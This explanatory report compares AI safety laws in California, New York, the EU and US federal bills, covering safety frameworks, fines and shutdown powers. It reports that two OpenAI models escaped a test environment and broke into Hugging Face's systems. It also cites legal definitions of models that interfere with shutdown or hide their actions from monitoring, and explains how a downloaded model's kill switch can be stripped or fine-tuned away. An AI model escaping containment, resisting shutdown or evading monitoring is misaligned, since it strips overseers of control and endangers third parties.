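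The Senate proposal's blocking power would go beyond SB 1047's release ban. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged its own model first, and California's Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. Under the Senate proposal, the government could stop the release first, and the company would have to challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, and said in September that he might hold one.

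## Leaving the detail to a code or to the developer's own plan

California and New York require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The states enforce that plan instead of judging whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The European Union put general safety duties in its statute and left the detail to a code of practice, which companies can choose to sign.

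The American approach requires developers to write their own safety frameworks, which several of them were already doing. Anthropic, for example, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing extreme risks, since 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, lists safety frameworks among four measures that recur across the proposals. It also found that modest bills mirroring industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed.

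### What a California framework must contain

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- applying safeguards based on the results
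- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
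- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The law specifies which subjects a developer's plan must cover but very little of what the plan must contain. Committee staff wrote that the bill sets no particular standards and asks developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer that never uses outside testers could probably say so and still comply.

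Legislators kept the framework in September 2025 but narrowed what the public sees. Staff wrote that the concessions to opponents included simplifying the disclosure requirements and removing risk assessments of internal use from public disclosure. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

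A developer can redact a published framework without prior approval where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A reader may therefore learn that a company has a threshold for biological weapons capability but not what it is.

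The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose the company in the previous section, which had promised a biology test by outside experts, drops that promise on 1 March and releases its model on 2 March. It could publish the revised framework as late as 31 March. Its transparency report, due by the day of release, would have to summarise the risk assessments and the role of third parties, so an attentive reader might notice the missing test. SB 53 does not make clear whether the company must keep following the old framework until it publishes the new one. A drafter could remove the doubt by making changes take effect only on publication.

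SB 53 also sets no test for the justification. "Our competitors do not run this test" would probably be enough.

New York's amended law takes the same approach, but developers have no duties under it until January 2027, so the compliance record to date comes from California.

### The European fight over self-regulation

In November 2023, the European Parliament and the member-state governments were in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act. Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the three governments opposed statutory rules for these models and wanted codes for an interim period rather than untested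 norms.

They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. TechInformed reported that their plan would require developers to produce model cards, which are short documents describing a model. The plan was described as "mandatory", but Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Critics blamed the plan on pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the leading French and German developers, and a group of AI experts wrote to the German government in protest.

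The three governments lost on the main point, because the December 2023 deal put binding duties in the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Codes instead became a way for providers to show that they comply. A provider that does not sign a code must satisfy the Commission by other means.

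Some features of the final Act look like concessions to the joint paper. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began, which resembles the period without sanctions that the paper had proposed, but EU laws often have grace periods. The heavier duties apply only to the most capable models, which suited the European companies, but negotiators were already discussing a tiered approach in October, before the paper appeared. The paper's objection to statutory duties failed, and its influence on the rest of the text is uncertain.

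### How the code changed, and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 participants had a chance to comment. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk, while the chapters on transparency and copyright apply more widely.

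The safety chapter had 16 commitments in the third draft and 10 in the final version, partly because the experts merged some of them. The change to which risks every signatory must assess was more substantial. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of optional risks. The final code names four compulsory ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the final text partly reversed the third draft's change. Many participants asked for different things, so it is hard to attribute these changes to any one group.

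By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly on copyright. A reader of the California debate might have expected the opposite, since the chapter xAI accepted covers catastrophic risk.

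A company that signs the code's safety chapter must still write its own plan, called a safety and security framework. SB 53 has a similar requirement, but the two frameworks differ in legal status.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the safety duty | The developer's framework | The Act |
| Who writes the detailed plan | The developer | The developer, following the code if it has signed |
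| Who receives the plan | The public, with redactions | The Commission's AI Office, unredacted; the public may get a summary |
| What happens after a change | Publication with a justification within 30 days | Notice to the AI Office within five business days |
| Can a weak plan break the law if the developer follows it? | Generally not, if it covers the ten subjects honestly | Yes, if it leaves systemic risk without adequate mitigation |

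The last row matters most for a drafter. A European provider that promises too little in its plan can still be in breach, because the statute requires it to mitigate the risk whatever the plan contains. But the public may see less of the plan in Europe than in California.

### Flexibility and the power to lower the standard

The case for leaving the detail to developers rests on how little anyone knows about making these models safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, says that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices and requiring them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. The approach comes from the 2025 report by Bommasani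 and colleagues. Scott Singer worked on both documents, so the newer study is not an independent assessment of the approach.

John Bailey makes a similar argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for AEI, a free-market think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A hypothetical example supports him. Suppose a 2024 statute had required every developer to use a particular written virology quiz. Once all the leading models scored near 100%, the quiz could no longer distinguish between them, but companies would have to keep running it until legislators amended the law.

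The main objection is that a company can lower the standard it must meet. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

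The law may also discourage companies from making specific promises. Suppose one company commits to 100 hours of testing by outside biologists, while another commits to "appropriate" testing. Both then do 60 hours. The first has broken its commitment and the second probably has not, so the company with the clearer plan faces more legal risk. But public comparison encourages specific plans, because journalists and customers can see which ones are vague. How much this restrains a company depends on whether anyone with influence over it reads the plans.

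The California Legislature seems to have known that disclosure alone would not be enough. It wrote in its findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not make such care a legal duty.

### Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics of self-written standards had warned of this kind of change.

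But Anthropic had chosen a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for legal compliance. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which introduced the framework, describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law or differ from it. Dropping the pledge from the scaling policy therefore did not, by itself, trigger SB 53's duty to publish a justification.

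The result would have been much the same if the pledge had been in the compliance framework. Anthropic could have removed it, published the new version and explained why. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This could cover claims in a voluntary policy, but openly withdrawing a promise is not a false statement.

In its December post, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, the company publicly abandoned one of its own, on terms that depended on its competitors. At most, SB 53 could have required Anthropic to make the change public, which it had already done.

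The episode supports the objection more than the case for flexibility. Unsettled science is a good reason to let a developer replace a bad test with a better one, but a weaker reason to let it drop a commitment because a rival is close behind. The rival's progress does not make the developer's model any safer. A minimum set by the state would address that problem more directly because it would also bind any rival subject to the state's law.

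Keeping the scaling policy in a separate document, outside the law, still has some merit. If every voluntary promise became enforceable, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer of them, so bringing the scaling policy within the law might have made it shorter.

### The first year of compliance

The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this rating required safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

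OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests.

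Nathan Calvin, who had supported SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release.

OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it to its own model and then explained what it meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no similar rule for frameworks. If the explanation in the safety report changed the framework, rather than only clarifying its existing meaning, OpenAI should have published a revised version with a justification. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public SB 53 case over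 the model appears to have followed.

The dispute does show that the law's disclosure rules partly worked. The Midas Project based its complaint on the framework and the model report that OpenAI had published. An outsider could see the possible mismatch but could not tell whether it was real without knowing more about OpenAI's tests.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed a larger gap. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The ten framework subjects include a review before release or extensive internal use, but a model can cause harm during testing, before either stage.

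In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, since OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier but had also just seen its own models do what the amendment was meant to address.

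California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both based on law older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim of unlawful practices can be based on a breach of another statute. But Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions only "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, so Bonta seems to have relied mainly on general law, not on SB 53.

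He alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive and wants a court to change its practices and take any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wrote that the true extent of the violations was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI responded to the allegation by saying that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major laboratory faced the same problem. Even so, the complaint is an awkward one for a prosecutor to make when a transparency law has been in effect for ten months.

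Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom released recommendations that would change the basis of SB 53. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the baseline would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards. Developers might still write their own frameworks, but they could no longer comply merely by following a weak one. This would bring California closer to the European arrangement.

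*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation that he wants passed before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

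## Fixing penalties and the liability for false statements

Drafters also have to decide how much to fine developers who break the law and how to punish lying about safety. Earlier versions of SB 1047 could have sent executives to prison for lying to the state, but legislators removed that clause in August 2024. Legislators in California and New York later cut the maximum fines in their bills to a tenth of the earlier figures but kept most of the disclosure duties.

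### Three bases for a maximum

The final text of California's SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for any later violation at 30%. That cost was based on average cloud prices at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz approved of using market prices because they prevented "Hollywood Accounting", in which a company arranges its accounts to its own advantage.

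New York began with a similar formula. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, capped penalties at 5% and then 15% of the total computing cost of all the developer's frontier models. Developers would have reported that total to the Attorney General with their yearly audit. By June legislators had dropped the audit and the cost report, which left no reported figure for calculating a percentage. The version that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's later print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used fixed sums of $10 million and $30 million.

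New York's change from percentage-based fines to fixed sums most helped the developers with the highest computing costs. The two formulas give the same fines for a developer with $200 million in total computing costs. For one with $1 billion, the percentages would have allowed fines of $50 million and $150 million, five times the fixed sums.

In the summer of 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53's penalty as "unspecified". Legislators then set a fixed maximum of $10 million and reduced it to $1 million in September. New York's chapter amendment reduced the state's fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

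Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### One developer under each formula

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $200 million on computing to train one frontier model. Its revenue is about $55 million a day, or $2.3 million an hour.

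| Text | Maximum, first violation | Maximum, later violation | Time needed to earn the first maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | $20 million | $60 million | About 9 hours |
| RAISE, as introduced | $10 million | $30 million | About 4 hours |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | About 4 hours |
| SB 53, as signed | $1 million | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | $1 million | $3 million | 26 minutes |
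| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million | 11 days |

A company that cared only about fines would take a precaution if it cost less than the fine for omitting it multiplied by the chance of having to pay. If that chance is one in four, the maximum fine under SB 53 justifies spending up to $250,000, and the EU maximum justifies up to $150 million. Leaving aside the cost of a delayed launch, a $500,000 test by outside biologists would be worth running in Europe but not in California.

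For SB 1047, the same calculation gives $5 million, but only if the state were certain to meet the bill's condition of actual harm or an imminent threat. If omitting the test had a one in 100 chance of leading to either, the figure falls to $50,000, a fifth of that for SB 53. SB 1047's fine would have deterred this omission better than SB 53's only if that chance exceeded one in 20. The comparison slightly understates SB 1047's deterrent because the bill also let the Attorney General seek monetary and punitive damages.

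Few companies care only about fines. A state lawsuit also brings bad publicity and legal costs, and may frighten customers. Those effects would exist with almost any maximum fine, so they are a reason to have an enforceable duty, but they do not show that a maximum of $1 million is enough.

The formulas also differ widely in how they treat small developers. The laboratory in the earlier example, with $40 million in yearly revenue and a model that cost $167 million to train, would have faced a first fine of up to $16.7 million under SB 1047, or 42% of its revenue. In the EU, the €15 million alternative would apply, because 3% of its turnover is $1.2 million. The California and New York frontier laws would not fine it. *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) imposes the penalty only on a "large frontier developer", and New York's penalty section has the same restriction.

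The penalty sections in both states therefore set no fine for smaller frontier developers that breach their duties to publish reports, disclose incidents and avoid false statements. The state might instead use a general statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law. A drafter who wants a penalty for breaching these lighter duties could add a smaller fine for smaller companies.

### Counting violations

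SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million "per violation" but does not define a violation. If a company releases three models without a test it committed to in its framework, it may have committed one violation or three. Falsely telling the public that it ran the test would probably be a separate violation, because the statute lists false statements and departures from a framework separately.

The answer matters more in New York, where later violations carry higher penalties. If the Attorney General proved five violations in one lawsuit, California's maximum penalty would be $5 million. New York's would be $13 million if every violation after the first counts as "subsequent", but $5 million if that word requires an earlier penalty. Under the first reading, the June 2025 version would have allowed $130 million. SB 1047 would have allowed $260 million if all five violations met its harm condition.

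SB 1047 capped total fines for auditors and cloud companies, but not for developers. Auditors and cloud companies faced fines of up to $50,000 or $100,000 per violation, and up to $10 million in total for related violations. The EU Act does not multiply fines by the number of breaches. Instead, the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

New York's only daily fine is for breaking its registration rules. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. A new office in the state's financial regulator can impose a fine of $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any unpaid contribution to the office's costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which the $20 billion developer earns in about ten minutes. The same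 section also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing, which probably matters more than the fine.

Legislators set penalties by the day for registration but not for the other duties, so a court might infer that a framework published 40 days late is one violation, not 40.

### Perjury and the threat of jail

The July 2024 version of California's SB 1047 required a developer to certify that it had complied with the bill's safety requirements, under penalty of perjury. It had to do this within 30 days of first releasing a model and also each year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certificate, which covered the harms the model might cause, the risk that the company's safety plan would prove insufficient, and how the signer had checked compliance.

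Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something important that one knows to be false, and it carries two to four years' imprisonment. The penalty therefore applied to executives who lied in certificates, not to engineers whose models were misused by others or executives whose honest assessments turned out to be wrong.

Opponents often described the risk much more broadly, as jail for developers whose products other people misused. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a critical commentary, noted that the state Senate's Appropriations Committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's main expenses. The bill did affect criminal law. According to its own summary, it expanded the crime of perjury, and any such expansion could put someone in jail. The committee's listing is therefore poor evidence that the bill would jail developers for accidents.

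A narrower version of the objection had more merit. The July text required certification of compliance with duties that depended on "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable safeguards". Hyperdimensional argued that experts still disagreed about what counted as good safety and security practice. An executive could know whether a test had taken place, but not whether a court would later consider the safeguards reasonable. Under California's Penal Code, stating without qualification something one does not know to be true is also equivalent to stating something one knows to be false. Honest belief is generally a defence, but a cautious lawyer would still hesitate to let a client sign the certification.

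In August 2024, legislators replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. A senior officer still had to sign it, but no longer under penalty of perjury. They also changed one required item from "the nature and magnitude" of possible harms to "an assessment of" their nature and magnitude. The officer would then have reported the company's opinion, which is harder to prove false.

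In reply to the jail argument, Calvin said that the amended bill "imposes no new criminal liability". Existing law on false filings would still apply, so a deliberate lie could have had criminal consequences, though he did not name the statute or its penalty. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), took the removal of criminal penalties to reflect "input from the technology community". That supports counting the removal as a result of effective opposition.

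A less drastic amendment could have kept perjury for statements of plain fact, such as whether the company ran a named test and what the result was, and required only an honest opinion about whether its safeguards were adequate. This would have answered the stronger objection and left a serious deterrent against lying.

### False statements without perjury

A separate rule in SB 1047 prohibited companies from making false or materially misleading statements about a safety plan, but only if the statements already violated state law, including competition statutes such as the Unfair Competition Law. The August amendments left this rule in place.

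According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. In September 2025, in response to opponents, legislators exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

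The exception applies only if the developer made the false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that outside biologists have tested its model, when it had cancelled the test. If the executive responsible for the announcement knew this, the exception does not apply. If she believed, from an old schedule, that the test had taken place, she acted in good faith, but a court might find it unreasonable that she did not check. If the testing team had assured her in writing that the test was complete, the exception would probably protect the company.

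| Text | Statements covered | State of mind | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Signed certificate of compliance | Knowing falsehood | Two to four years' imprisonment for the signer |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Statements or omissions in or about required documents | Knowing | Company fine of up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, as signed | Statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Good faith and reasonable belief excuse the company | Company fine of up to $1 million |
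| RAISE, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Company fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

California replaced a severe penalty for one kind of lie with a mild one that covers many kinds of false statement. SB 53 can apply to blog posts as well as signed filings, and to careless statements as well as deliberate ones, but no individual risks prison under it.

The same wording, which opponents had won as a concession in California, made New York's rule stricter in some respects. The June version applied only if a developer "knowingly" misled the public or the state. The 2026 amendment removed that word and adopted California's exception, so a careless falsehood can now break the law. It also extended the rule beyond the required documents to other statements about catastrophic risk. But the rule no longer mentions omissions, so a developer that leaves something out breaks it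 only if the omission makes what it did publish misleading. The maximum fine also fell by 90%.

The EU's larger fines, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, can also apply to a provider that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

### Why the fines fell and the disclosure duties stayed

In California, committee staff listed the penalty cut among the concessions to opponents, which is direct evidence that the opposition was effective. The expert report and the SB 1047 veto both came before legislators chose the $10 million figure, so neither explains why they reduced it a few weeks later.

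Companies had less reason to fight the disclosure duties than the fines. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's amended text, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks. The duty therefore added little work for them, while a fine was a new cost. A fine is also easy to negotiate because the sponsor can reduce it without redrafting the rest of the bill. Wiener may have decided that a law requiring a public framework, with a small fine, was better than a vetoed bill with a larger one.

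One weakness of this explanation is that, for a company earning $20 billion a year, the difference between $1 million and $10 million is about four hours of revenue, which hardly justifies a lobbying campaign. The cut mattered more to a company just above the $500 million threshold, for which $10 million is 2% of yearly revenue. Large companies may still have worried that a prosecutor would count many violations, or that other states would copy the figure. Utah's HB 286 did later use maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

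Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) reports that technology companies lobbied aggressively in New York and that Hochul pressed the penalties "substantially downward", leaving stakes it calls "modest". It also credits her with making clear that developers can blame third parties for a harm, but the version that both houses passed in June already had such a clause. Its account of the penalties is more reliable, because the June and final texts confirm the change.

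Hochul's stated reason, that the bill lacked specificity, might justify rewriting its duties but does not explain the reduction, because the original $10 million maximum was as specific as the new $1 million one. DWT attributes the amendments to alignment with California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the new penalties are closer to California's. Alignment explains the $1 million maximum for a first violation but not the $3 million maximum for later ones, which California does not have. Every version of the New York bill set the later maximum at three times the first, so the negotiators may have divided the June figures by ten.

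## Requiring a shutdown capability or a power to stop a model

Some legislators have wanted not only fines but also a way to shut down a dangerous model. In the fight over California's SB 1047, people used the phrase "kill switch" for three provisions. One required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. Another required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's training run. The third allowed courts to order a developer to shut down or delete a model. Only a court's order would itself have stopped a model, because the other two provisions required only the ability to do so.

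| Provision in SB 1047 | After the June 2024 committee amendments | As passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's ability to shut down | Required before training begins; covers the training run, the model and the derivatives the developer controls | Kept |
| Cloud operator's ability to cut off a customer | Covers computing that the customer uses to train or operate a model | Kept |
| Court order to shut down or delete | Available only for harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No longer named, though general injunctions remain |

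The August change to court orders probably made little difference to shutdowns, because a judge could still have used an ordinary injunction to make a developer stop running a model. It may have mattered more for deletion, because a judge might hesitate to order the deletion of a model that cost over $100 million unless a statute mentioned deletion.

Under the June text, the proposed Frontier Model Division would also have published guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. Calvin names three duties that passed to another agency when legislators removed the division in August, and the emergency guidance is not among them.

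According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the cloud duty applied only to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. Running at 40% of its maximum, a cluster at that threshold could train a model using 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size could do it in under ten months, but its operator would not have had to be able to shut the run down. A drafter could close this gap by basing the duty on how much computing a customer buys instead of on the size of the cluster.

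### Whether the duty reached downloaded copies

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, making it harder to release them openly. The bill's 5 June text gave this complaint some basis, because it defined a "full shutdown" as stopping every copy and derivative on computers held by the developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". Read literally, this required a developer to be able to stop a copy that a stranger was running in someone else's data centre.

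The bill did exempt models under a standard open licence, which anyone can accept, but it described this indirectly as a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. The Chamber reasonably called the exemption "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

Later in June, the committee rewrote the definition so that a developer could put the switch in the hardware that trains or runs the model. The new definition also excluded downloaded copies, altered or not, because the developer did not control them. Staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

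This is one of the clearer cases of effective opposition to the bill. Staff quoted the Chamber's objection, acknowledged the open-source community's worry and changed the definition in response. The change narrowed the shutdown duty, but the duty stayed in the bill until the veto.

### What a switch cannot reach

The committee replied accurately, but in doing so conceded that the switch would not work on the copies that are hardest to control. At one byte each, the weights of model B, the earlier trillion-parameter example, take up about a terabyte. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, and someone with a one-gigabit connection can download them in a little over two hours.

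A built-in switch would not help much once a model's weights have been downloaded. The downloader chooses the software that runs the weights, so they can remove any check that requires permission from the developer's server. The developer could instead train the model to stop when it receives a secret phrase, but the downloader can block the phrase or try to fine-tune the behaviour away. Governments could order websites to take down the files and cloud companies to stop running them. That would make the model harder to get and more expensive to use at scale, but it would not affect copies on private machines or in uncooperative countries.

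Closed models have the same weakness if a thief takes the weights or a model copies itself elsewhere. A shutdown duty therefore depends on the developer's security and on how quickly the developer notices that something is wrong. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

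Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a shutdown capability. A developer's framework must explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. A sensible framework would mention shutting down the model, but it doesn't have to. New York's registration rule is the closest to a power to stop a model, since it can stop one if required paperwork is missing.

Opposition does not explain the missing duty well. The committee had already dealt with the main objection in 2024, and Governor Newsom's veto message did not criticise the shutdown requirement. The duty probably disappeared along with the rest of SB 1047's state-set standards. Newsom has since moved towards supporting a shutdown power, and CalMatters reported that his November 2026 recommendations included a kill switch to halt dangerous releases.

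### Who could order a stop, and when

Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The power applies to the EU market, so a developer could keep running the same model in California.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act and Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced on 23 July 2026, would create emergency powers. Senate negotiators have discussed another, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban some systems.

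| Text | Who decides | What permits a stop | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a new finding |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | No fixed limit |
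| Senate draft, September 2026 | The federal government | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Unpublished |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a new department | The model's capabilities | Permanent for superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act has the most careful procedure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A longer order would need a written finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to federal court. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful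 defiance would be a crime.

The bill's text from the US House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than "imminent" suggests. In the earlier example of a one in 1,000 chance of mass casualties over five years, the risk is arguably present today, so the Secretary might be able to act. The sponsors should define how soon the harm must be likely to occur if they want the power to apply only in emergencies. If they want the Secretary to be able to act early, the word "imminent" will only give developers an argument in court.

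The Secretary would also need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists consulting on emergency orders among the many jobs of the new Under Secretary's office. Forty-five days would give an understaffed office little time to turn a preliminary determination into a written finding.

The Senate draft's power to block releases would apply earlier, before the public has the model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators disagree mainly over who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. For open-weight models, a power to act before release is more useful than any emergency order, because after release some copies are beyond the reach of any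 order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. The department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, as well as the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

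The department could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The term includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also includes cases, even without damage, where a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last of these is so broad that it might cover an AI agent deleting a folder it was supposed to tidy, although the department's response would have to be proportionate.

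A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The maximum fine for defying an order would be $20 million a day, which is more than a third of the daily revenue of the developer in the previous section, with its $20 billion in yearly revenue.

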